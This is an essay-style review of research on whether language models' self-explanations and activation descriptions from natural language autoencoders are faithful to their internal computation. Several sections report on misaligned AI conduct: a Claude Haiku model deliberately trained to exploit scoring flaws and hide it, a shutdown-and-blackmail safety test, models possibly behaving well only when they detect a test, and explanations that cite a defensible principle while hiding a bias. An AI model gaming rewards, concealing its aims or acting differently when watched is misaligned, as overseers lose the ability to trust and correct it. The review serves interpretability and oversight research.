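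Every model's explanations therefore helped observers predict its answers, but they closed less than half of the gap. Some of the gap can't be closed, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always predicted the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8 percent, while observers given the explanations reached 35.6 percent. NSG also varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8 percent for questions about diabetes and 6 percent for the moral dilemmas.

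### Whom should the car hit?

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 5 to 15 percent of cases. The rate was highest for the smallest models and was 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Someone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to choose to continue whoever was in the way. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

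Both of GPT-5.2's choices fit a preference for saving women, but the principle it cited fits only one of them. Each model answered each question only once, so this pair of choices could be a coincidence. If the preference did determine its choices, GPT-5.2 instead cited a principle that many people would find easier to defend.

But concealed bias doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. When models predicted people's income, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts. This differs from the nursing example, perhaps because Matton and colleagues chose questions designed to bring out social bias.

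### When the observer is a person

Explanations that help a language model predict another model's answers might not help a human reader do the same. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both kinds of predictor in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used yes-or-no questions that take a little reasoning, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?", and variations such as "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Participants saw a "robot's" answer to the original question and guessed its answer to the variation, once before seeing its explanation and once after. The researchers told them to predict the robot's answer regardless of their own opinion.

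Explanations improved the accuracy of both the people and the model judges. Across the judges' tests, a weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one about 15, since the stronger one already predicted better without explanations. These gains are much larger than those Mayne and colleagues found, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because Hong and Roth's judges could apparently decline to guess. For one kind of question, the weaker judge's initial accuracy was 40.5 percent, worse than chance, so some of the improvement probably came from guessing more often. The people saw explanations only from GPT-4, now an old model.

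Hong and Roth also compared chains of thought with explanations that the models wrote after answering. The later explanations helped the judges slightly more, although they couldn't have contributed to the answers. Evidently, an explanation can help someone predict the result without being a step in the computation.

### Explanations from another model

Another experiment by Mayne and colleagues helps to show where the explanations' predictive value comes from. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to the computation behind the first model's answer.

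Observers did a little worse with these substitutes. For the GPT-5 models, NSG fell from 35.9 percent to 31.7, and for Google's Gemma 3 models from 35.0 to 33.2. Mayne and colleagues see the difference as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decisions, meaning information that an outsider lacks. The advantage appeared in all five model families, including Gemma 3, which doesn't write a separate chain of thought to draw on.

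But the substitutes kept 88 to 95 percent of the gain. An outsider could therefore have provided most of the predictive value by asking what usually leads to such an answer. Nisbett and Wilson noticed something similar in people: outsiders gave the same reasons for a choice as the person who had made it. Models from different families learn from similar text and probably weigh a patient's chest pain in similar ways, so one model can often guess well about another.

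A self-explanation that leaves out one influence can still predict most cases correctly, as with the film review. It will therefore seem useful in a test that averages over many cases, because it improves predictions overall. If a test changes only the missing influence, the same explanation will be unfaithful whenever that influence affects the answer.

An explanation may list every fact that influenced a model's answer and still be wrong about how the model used them. The schoolbook account of 36 + 59, in which Claude carries the 1, includes the right inputs and leads to the right sum. As long as Claude adds correctly, someone who believes this account will predict all of Claude's answers.

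### Training models to explain themselves

If explanations are unfaithful because nothing in training links them to the computation, developers could try to add that link. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They added to a question either a random word or an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and recorded whether the model's answer changed. A faithful explanation should mention the insertion if it changed the answer and leave it out otherwise. Before training, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation was near zero.

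The researchers first trained the models on examples to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed their decision. When the insertion was an opinion, the correlation between Llama's replies and the truth rose from 0.04 to 0.66. But when asked to explain an answer, the same models often failed to disclose the influence they had learned to detect, and wrote that the insertion had made no difference.

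The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward a model when its explanation mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no influence. The correlation between influence and mention rose to between 0.40 and 0.66. The improvement carried over to question sets the models hadn't trained on, but much less to other kinds of influence. Training Llama on random words had a small effect on whether it mentioned opinions, with a correlation of 0.18. Training it on opinions had no effect on whether it mentioned random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

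Some of the improvement may also be an artefact. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions were influential, and they didn't update the record as the models changed, so a model could have gained reward partly by changing its decisions to match the old record. They acknowledge this, and also that their search for mentions could miss a paraphrase.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on odd behavior that arose without any cue planted as a test. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it claimed that the function returns values from 2 to 9 for the inputs 10 and 2, when the real range is 2 to 11. When the researchers' system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in one of 30 attempts. The misleading names had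 apparently caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and trained models to predict whether a particular edit would change their behavior. The models got much better at this, including on planted hints, which were not part of the training. But they did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model given the same transcript. In a separate test, a model trained on data about another model's behavior predicted that behavior as well as the other model did itself. The researchers therefore found no evidence of privileged access, unlike Mayne and colleagues. But the models in this test were small and the task was to answer yes or no, so it may have missed an advantage as small as the few points that Mayne and colleagues found.

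Training a model on full written explanations had mixed results. The model learned to imitate the style of well-tested explanations without doing the tests, so it made confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Its new explanations helped weak observers predict its behavior, but the wrong predictions misled strong observers.

### Prediction as a common standard

Karvonen and colleagues propose judging all explanations of behavior by whether they help someone predict it, since the true causes are usually unknown. The same test works for a highlight, a self-explanation or a description of an activation, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. It also lets anyone check a result instead of arguing about whether an explanation sounds right.

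Failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it. GPT-5.2's swerve is evidence against the principle it cited, but if it had continued both times, its choices would also have fit every other rule that recommends continuing. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations on different runs. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make the answers worse. Testing each question many times, as Matton and colleagues did, addresses the variation between runs but not the effect of asking for an explanation.

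*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a related argument about language models that explain human choices. Predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it are different achievements, and each needs its own evidence. A system could do well on the first two without identifying why people made those choices. Wang wants researchers to show that an explanation does better than such weaker alternatives. For self-explanations, the substitute from another model can serve as the alternative. By that standard, the relevant result for the GPT-5 models is the 4 points by which their own explanations did better than the substitute, rather than the full 36.

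A prediction score also depends on the observer and the set of cases. Hong and Roth's weaker judge gained twice as much as the stronger one from the same explanations, and the explanations that Karvonen and colleagues trained helped one kind of observer while misleading another. A developer could raise the score by choosing a weaker observer, without improving the explanations.

When applied only to ordinary inputs, the standard can't distinguish the true two-path account of how Claude adds from the schoolbook account. An observer who knows that Claude adds two-digit numbers correctly can predict its answers perfectly without an explanation, so neither account can improve the predictions.

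A change inside the model could distinguish the schoolbook account from the account with two paths. Suppose an engineer replaces the 5 that the last-digit path gets from 6 + 9 with the 2 it would get from 1 + 1. Under the schoolbook account, there is now nothing to carry, the tens add up to 8, and the answer should be 82. Under the account with two paths, the estimate is still about 92 and the last digit is 2, so the answer should be 92. This is still a test of prediction, but an explanation would have to describe part of the internal causal process to pass it. Only people with access to the model's internals can run the test, which for most of the commercial models in these studies means the companies that built them.

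## Do verbal descriptions of a model's activations report its beliefs and plans?

When a model explains its own answer, it writes what it learned to write about such answers, which may have little to do with how it reached this particular answer. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders instead turn an activation from partway through the computation into English, so the text at least starts from the model's internal state. Some of these texts mention plans and suspicions, which people expect to find behind behavior. Whether to believe the descriptions depends largely on what the autoencoders' training rewards.

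### From numbers to words and back

An autoencoder learns to compress something and then rebuild it from the compressed version. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that compresses a language model's activations into text. The method uses three copies of the same model. The first, the target, stays unchanged, and the researchers record its activations at one layer. The second, the verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks for a description, with an activation inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages. The third, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and produces a new list of numbers meant to match the activation.

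Training pushes the new list towards the original. If h is the original activation, V(h) the description and R(V(h)) the rebuilt activation, then

Loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The double bars and the square mean that the two lists are subtracted number by number, and the squared differences added up. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from guessing the average activation, h̄, every time:

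FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error was 3, the FVE would be 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training doesn't work well from plain copies, because a model that has never received an activation in place of a word responds with nonsense. The researchers therefore use a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. So before the main training starts, the verbalizer has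 learned to write Claude's guesses about what another model might be thinking.

In the main training, the verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's output is to the original activation. It also gets a penalty if its writing drifts too far from how it wrote after the warm start. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions.

The loss compares only lists of numbers, so it doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The two models could in principle develop a private code in which, for example, "Tuesday" stood for sarcasm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstruction apparently depended mostly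 on the ordinary meaning of the words. These tests don't show whether the descriptions are true, because paraphrasing and translation also preserve the meaning of false sentences.

### Turning the rabbit into a mouse

The best evidence that the descriptions track something causal comes from editing them. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout this description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Claude's real activation at the line break.

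Claude then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

Adding a direction associated with mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not Claude had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions to Claude contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, and added the resulting difference to the activation at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit hadn't added the word "odd". A random change of the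 same kind had less effect. However, the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind Claude's choice. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the added numbers carry the content of the edit and Claude responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. On this reading, the state is causally connected to the choice, but it could just as easily be a representation of the instructions, or a leaning towards a certain output, as a belief.

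Both edits also test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a change in activation that has roughly the expected effect. Someone could presumably get a useful difference in activations from two handwritten descriptions, one about rabbits and one about mice, without using the verbalizer.

### Replies in Russian

Descriptions can also lead researchers to a cause they then confirm with other evidence. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The mention of vodka in one prompt does not seem to have caused the Russian reply, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the vodka came up, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language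 of the eventual reply well before Claude used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

Claude seemed to be treating the users as if they secretly spoke another language, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in its training data. They found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on these would learn to look for hints of a user's "real" language.

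This is a good result, but the descriptions may not have been necessary. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the autoencoders, described the odd behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 ranked the faulty translations first in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 ranked them first in only three, but in its top three in six. For the original paper's other three case studies, both models ranked the reported cause in their top three in at least eight of ten attempts, although Opus 4.1 ranked the planned rhyme first in only two. Still, an engineer with a list of guesses has to choose which to investigate, and evidence that the model represented "Russian" before the mention of vodka helps narrow the list.

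### An audit without the training data

A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate into recipes because it had learned from invented documents that the scoring system rewarded chocolate. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits. According to Anthropic, auditors that had an autoencoder but not the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Auditors without an autoencoder succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other tools for studying the model's internals.

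More than four in five attempts still failed. It is also unclear where the answer came from, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model and so had also been trained on the invented documents. Its description of the chocolate as a known bias of the scoring system might have come from the activation or from its own memory. The difference doesn't matter to an auditor, who learns the secret either way. But if the description came from memory, it doesn't report what the altered model was computing when it added the chocolate.

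### How many of the claims are true?

Descriptions make many claims about the text the target model was reading, and anyone with the text can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims for Opus 4.6, using another Claude model as the judge. About 64 percent of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people or things and 24 percent of claims about details. The false claims were usually on topic. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage.

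Smaller models do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for openly available models and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 percent of the claims in their descriptions. These figures may be slightly too harsh, since a correct remark about what the model expected next could count as unsupported. The descriptions were still informative, because a judge who had only the description could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates about 97 to 99 percent of the time.

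Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though a false claim should make the activation harder to reconstruct. Deleting true claims did hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstruction improved. Rewarding descriptions for how well they help a model remove noise from the activation largely prevented the increase, but more than 60 percent of the claims were still unsupported.

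The reconstructor seems to rely on the gist of a description. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took a released autoencoder and replaced specific claims in its descriptions with false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2 percent of the 1,517 claims. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test can miss claims that matter. Reconstruction still worked when the whole description was paraphrased, but failed when the content words were hidden.

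Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to test how closely different descriptions matched the same activation. The genuine description matched more closely than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed in one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the genuine description matched more closely only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 cases, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. Denamganaï had to assume that the genuine descriptions were true. The error rates above make that doubtful, but errors in those descriptions could not explain such a large difference between the two results.

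### Starting from false descriptions

If false claims reduce an autoencoder's performance so little, it might do well even when almost all its claims are false. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this on the small model Qwen2.5-7B in the summer of 2026, in an experiment that Lek and colleagues cite. They trained one autoencoder in the usual way and changed the warm start for another by asking Claude for statements that were related to each text but false. For example, the summary of an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art placed the craft's origins in Portuguese fishing villages.

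| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The version with the false start eventually rebuilt activations almost as well as the usual version, but more than 99 percent of its claims remained false. The usual version became less truthful as its reconstruction improved. A reader could not tell from the final FVE scores alone that one set of descriptions contained about ten times as many true claims as the other.

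Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. In a further run, every summary in the warm start ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it, then dropped it within 100 rounds of the main training. The sentence took up space and, because it was always the same, carried no information about the activation. False claims can carry information if they vary with the text. For example, if the verbalizer always invented a fishing village for texts about crafts, the reconstructor could learn to read "fishing village" as "craft".

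The score was probably also high because Claude's false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Zhang and Turner trained another autoencoder on only the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the text, and it scored 0.67. A few accurate words about the last token may be enough for most of the reconstruction.

The experiment used one fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own setup for that model, and nobody would choose a false warm start in practice. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder makes far more true claims, although its FVE of 0.61 is lower than either of these. Larger models may therefore produce much better descriptions, but a high FVE isn't evidence that they do. "True" here means only true of the text the model was reading, so a true description could still be wrong about what the model was doing with that text.

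### Naming a state and describing its role

Šekrst and Geld's main argument concerns that last possibility. A sentence can distinguish a state from others without correctly describing what the state does, and rebuilding an activation requires only that the sentence distinguish it.

In their example, a description links a state to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and adds that the model is "deciding to soften bad news". The first half helps the reconstructor roughly locate the activation. The second half gives the state a role, and readers will remember it because it sounds like a reason. But if the first half is already enough to rebuild the activation, the score stays the same when the second half is deleted, or replaced with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, provided the new words don't change the reconstruction. In that case, the score doesn't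 distinguish a correct explanation of the state from a wrong one or from none at all.

Suppressing the internal state could show whether it softens bad news or estimates social class. In the first case, a rejection letter should become blunter. In the second, the model should change how it adapts its language to different readers. Swapping Texas for California was a similar test, because it checked what the internal state contributed to the answer. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" would get the same reconstruction score if both led back to the same activation, though only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

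Šekrst and Geld admit that this case is idealized. In real descriptions, words about a state's role often change the reconstruction, as "rewarded" and "penalized" did. If a state is part of a plan, mentioning the plan may well help to reconstruct it, so training could favor some true claims about roles. They reply that the score depends on how close the words bring the reconstruction to the activation, whatever the reason. This fits the finding, from the experiments with deleted claims, that false claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones. But those claims were all about the text, as were the ones in Dingeto's and Denamganaï's tests. No one has measured how often a claim about a state's role makes no difference to the reconstruction, as the example supposes.

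### Does Claude believe it is being tested?

The difference matters most when developers use descriptions to find out what a model hasn't said. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and a secret it could use to blackmail him. In one run Claude declined to do so, and its written reasoning never suggested that the situation was artificial. But a description of its activations contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If Claude behaves well only because it thinks someone is testing it, the test is weak evidence of how it would behave otherwise.

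Nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect that belief and measured the result. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if a grading model found signs of awareness in any of them. By this measure, Anthropic reports, Claude was aware in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. In real conversations the figure was under 1 percent. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same. The measure also rose when the researchers pushed Claude's activations towards the pattern produced by a prompt announcing a test, and fell when they pushed them away from it.

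These results are good evidence that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the results don't show this state is a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial-sounding prompts, or the format of a benchmark, would have changed in the same way under all three manipulations. One published excerpt that counted as awareness reads "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognize that format without concluding anything about whether it is being tested.

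A reader who takes "Claude believes this is a test" literally will expect Claude to behave differently when it believes nobody is testing it. That prediction doesn't follow if Claude has only recognized a test's format. To find out which reading is right, researchers would have to change the activations being described and see whether Claude's behavior changed as the belief would predict, including in tests that share no obvious format.

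Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the percentages as degrees of belief, and recommend using them only for comparisons. They prefer descriptions to asking Claude because a question could prompt it to work out something it hadn't considered, and a deceptive model might lie. Training, by contrast, rewards the verbalizer for conveying as much of the activation as it can. Šekrst and Geld answer that even a complete and honest encoding could identify the state without specifying its role.

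### What the descriptions are good for

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether descriptions of a model's activations help predict its behavior. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model behaving oddly and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behavior. Opus could also request descriptions of the other model's activations at places it chose. The descriptions did not improve its predictions, or those of models from OpenAI and Google. They nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior. But for edits that did change the behavior, they named that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases.

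Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar division. They gave Qwen3-8B essays by people with nine different native languages and asked it to identify each writer's native language. It usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay, so the descriptions brought out information the model had encoded but couldn't report when asked. The descriptions were less useful for telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on that task stopped improving early in training, and changes to the method that helped with most other tasks didn't help with this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done under other circumstances, which would limit what even a better verbalizer could recover.

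They also reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded claims a judge could verify against the text. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could check only claims about the text, so a description might become more accurate about an essay and still make unfounded claims about what the model planned to do about it.

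Anthropic advises people to read the descriptions for themes instead of relying on single claims, and to confirm what they find by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens, because recurring claims about the text were more often true. In one case, Claude ignored a calculator rigged to return 492 and reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer while reading the question and relied on it. The researchers then traced the computation with a graph like the one for Dallas and found that the earlier answer outweighed the calculator's.

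Šekrst and Geld think this advice is sound but hardest to follow where people most want to use the tool. Researchers can trace how a model computes a sum, but they may have no independent record of a concealed aim or an unspoken suspicion to compare with the description. Šekrst and Geld propose printing claims about a state's role separately from the words that identify it, and marking those claims as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. The reconstructor provides an easy first check. If replacing "deciding to soften bad news" with something else doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the score never supported that clause. If the activation does change, researchers can add the difference to the model's own state, as they did with the mouse, and see whether the model delivers the bad news more harshly.

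## Does the intended use decide what an explanation should match?

A researcher who is looking for a model's concealed aims needs to know whether a description of its internal state is true. A doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy may only need to know which part of an X-ray to look at. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude from such differences that what an explanation should match depends on what it is for. Their argument is roughly this:

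1. People ask for explanations, and give them, for a purpose.
2. Different purposes need different information.
3. A good explanation gives the information that its purpose needs.
4. So neither the intent people expect nor the internal causal process is the right target for every explanation.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, though the premises are hard to dispute. Every purpose might need a different part of the internal causal process. The purpose would then decide which part to report, but every explanation would still have to match the computation. The conclusion also requires at least one legitimate purpose that an explanation can serve while being wrong about the computation.

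### Checking a contract

Suppose a model reads a tenancy agreement, concludes that the tenant owes a cleaning fee, and highlights clause 12. Jacovi and Goldberg describe three uses for a highlight: dispute, debugging and advice. A tenant who disputes the fee can object that the model ignored clause 15, or that clause 12 doesn't support its answer. A developer debugging the model wants to know whether it looked at the wrong clause or misread the right one, because these faults need different fixes. A tenant who wants advice uses the highlight to decide whether to trust the answer.

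The dispute and the repair will both go wrong if clause 12 had nothing to do with the model's answer. But a tenant who wants advice and can read the clause herself can check whether it makes her liable for the fee, however the model reached its answer. An unfaithful highlight can therefore serve a legitimate purpose. If the clause is too technical for her, though, and she trusts the answer because the model seems to have used the right clause, she is relying on the highlight to show what the model actually used.

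The philosopher Carlos Zednik has similarly proposed matching questions to stakeholders, since different questions about an opaque system need different kinds of answers. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, argues that the right explanation depends on who is asking and why, but that this doesn't make all explanations equally good. He also distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the larger system it belongs to.

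Suppose a model scores patients' risk of heart disease using their weight and blood pressure. An engineer lowers one patient's recorded weight by 10 kilos without changing anything else, and the score falls from 8 to 7. The patient wants to know what would happen if she really lost 10 kilos. Her blood pressure would probably fall too, so her score might drop to 6. Both answers are causally accurate, but each would mislead the person who needed the other. In this case, the intended use determines which causal question to answer, but it isn't a reason to depart from the causes.

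### The doctor and the carriage-builder

Pragmatic theories tie explanation to the needs of the person asking. In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, one of their best-known defenders, quoted an example about a death on the road. A doctor might give the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen took this to show that explanations have no common core, because what counts as relevant changes with the context. Critics replied that without some limit on relevance, anything could explain anything.

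Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) give a simpler reading in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. All four people cite parts of the same causal story, and each chooses the part that will help their listeners make a decision. The barrister's jury has to decide whether to convict, while the carriage-builder's colleagues have to design the next carriage. The speaker's profession matters only because it suggests who the audience is. If the doctor had witnessed the crash and a court asked whether the driver was distracted, describing the victim's internal injuries would not help.

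Harding and colleagues illustrate this with a thatched house that burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks Alice why it burned down. He knows about both the thatch and the drought but not which of them matters, and he thinks the four possibilities below are equally likely. The numbers show how good each choice would be for him.

| What causes such fires | Keep the roof | Replace it |
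|---|---|---|
| Thatch alone | −1 | 0 |
| Drought alone | +1 | 0 |
| Thatch and drought together | −1 | 0 |
| Either one | −1 | 0 |

In fact it takes both thatch and drought. Alice can truthfully say "because the roof was thatched" or "because there was a drought", and each answer rules out one possibility. Before she speaks, keeping the roof is worth −0.5 to Bob on average. The answer about thatch lowers this to −1, while the answer about the drought raises it to about −0.33. Replacing the roof is the better choice in all three cases. But Harding and colleagues allow for listeners who sometimes choose badly, and who do so less often when the options differ more in value. For such a listener, the answer about thatch is more useful. The answer about the drought, although true, makes him slightly more likely to keep a dangerous roof than if Alice had said nothing.

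In this account, an answer has to cite an actual cause, and usefulness only ranks the answers that do. Harding and colleagues borrow an example of a man who takes birth control pills. Someone who didn't know that men can't get pregnant might be less surprised that he didn't become pregnant after hearing about the pills, but the pills don't explain it.

### Should the patient have a biopsy?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn the idea of usefulness into a way of measuring an explanation's value. To apply it, a researcher has to specify the actions someone can take, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility, which is a score for every combination of action and state. The value of a piece of information is the amount it adds to the average score of someone who makes the best possible use of it:

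Value = average over v of [max over a of E(u(a, s) | v)] − max over a of E(u(a, s))

Here a is the action, s the state, u the utility and v the information. E is the expected score, given what the person knows.

Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount, ε, in both cases. The doctor should therefore do a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above ε.

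Suppose that ε is 0.5 and that 40 out of 100 patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing about individual patients does best by leaving them all alone, which scores 0.5 per patient, compared with 0.4 for doing a biopsy on everyone. Now suppose that X-rays look suspicious for 40 patients, 32 of whom have the disease, and clear for the other 60, 8 of whom have it. Biopsies for the first group score 32 points and leaving the second group alone scores 30, an average of 0.62 per patient. The X-rays therefore raise the score by 0.12 per patient. Guo and colleagues got about the same figure from real hospital records and chest X-rays, also with ε at 0.5.

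With the same patients and X-rays, ε might instead be 0.1 because the disease is so dangerous that leaving anyone untested has almost no value. Even a patient with a clear X-ray has a 13 percent chance of disease, so the doctor should then do a biopsy on everyone, with or without the X-rays, which no longer have any value for the decision.

The example is crude because it gives the same score for not treating a sick patient as for not treating a healthy one, which no doctor would accept. A more realistic utility function would change the figures but not the method.

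### What an ideal doctor would learn

Now suppose the doctor also has a model that uses the X-ray to put one patient's risk at 80 percent and marks a shadow on the left lung as its explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the X-ray and the prediction gains nothing from the mark.

The proof works because a program computed the mark from the X-ray and the prediction, so the mark can't contain any information about the patient that isn't already in those two. An ideal reasoner already knows how often patients with exactly this X-ray have the disease, and the mark doesn't change that frequency. The prediction is also redundant for anyone who has all the information the model received.

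Anyone who offers an explanation therefore assumes that the reader falls short of this ideal, as every human reader does. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Some people perceive the evidence imperfectly, like a tired doctor who overlooks the shadow. Others judge the evidence correctly but don't always choose the best action. The mark could help the tired doctor by making the shadow easier to find.

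So nobody can judge an explanation's value by examining it alone. The same mark might keep a beginner from making a mistake but be no use to a specialist. An explanation can even help when it isn't about the patient. For example, a warning that the model is often wrong could lead a doctor to rely more on a physical examination, whose results the model doesn't have.

Guo and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation for the X-ray model. Two were feature attributions, and two showed the doctor a similar patient with either the same prediction or the opposite one. The similar patients were more informative about the disease than the feature attributions, but every kind of explanation was far less informative on its own than the X-ray. The study also applied a set of rules to radiology reports to generate the decisions doctors might make without explanations. The explanations added little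 to these decisions, but this result isn't evidence about real doctors because the decisions came from rules.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments with people. In one, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without help. Highlighted words raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and examples of similar reviews by about 8. In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive, and no kind of explanation changed their accuracy by more than about 2 points. People can already tell whether a review is positive, so the explanations had little to add. Testing people without explanations would have been enough to predict this.

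The broader evidence is discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in 74 papers published between 2020 and mid-2023, found that explanations didn't significantly improve decisions. Guo and colleagues cite it as covering "370 studies", but 370 is the number of effect sizes, meaning separate measurements of a difference in performance.

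On average, people working with an AI system did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the system. Whether the system gave an explanation did not significantly affect either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to questions such as how to divide the work.

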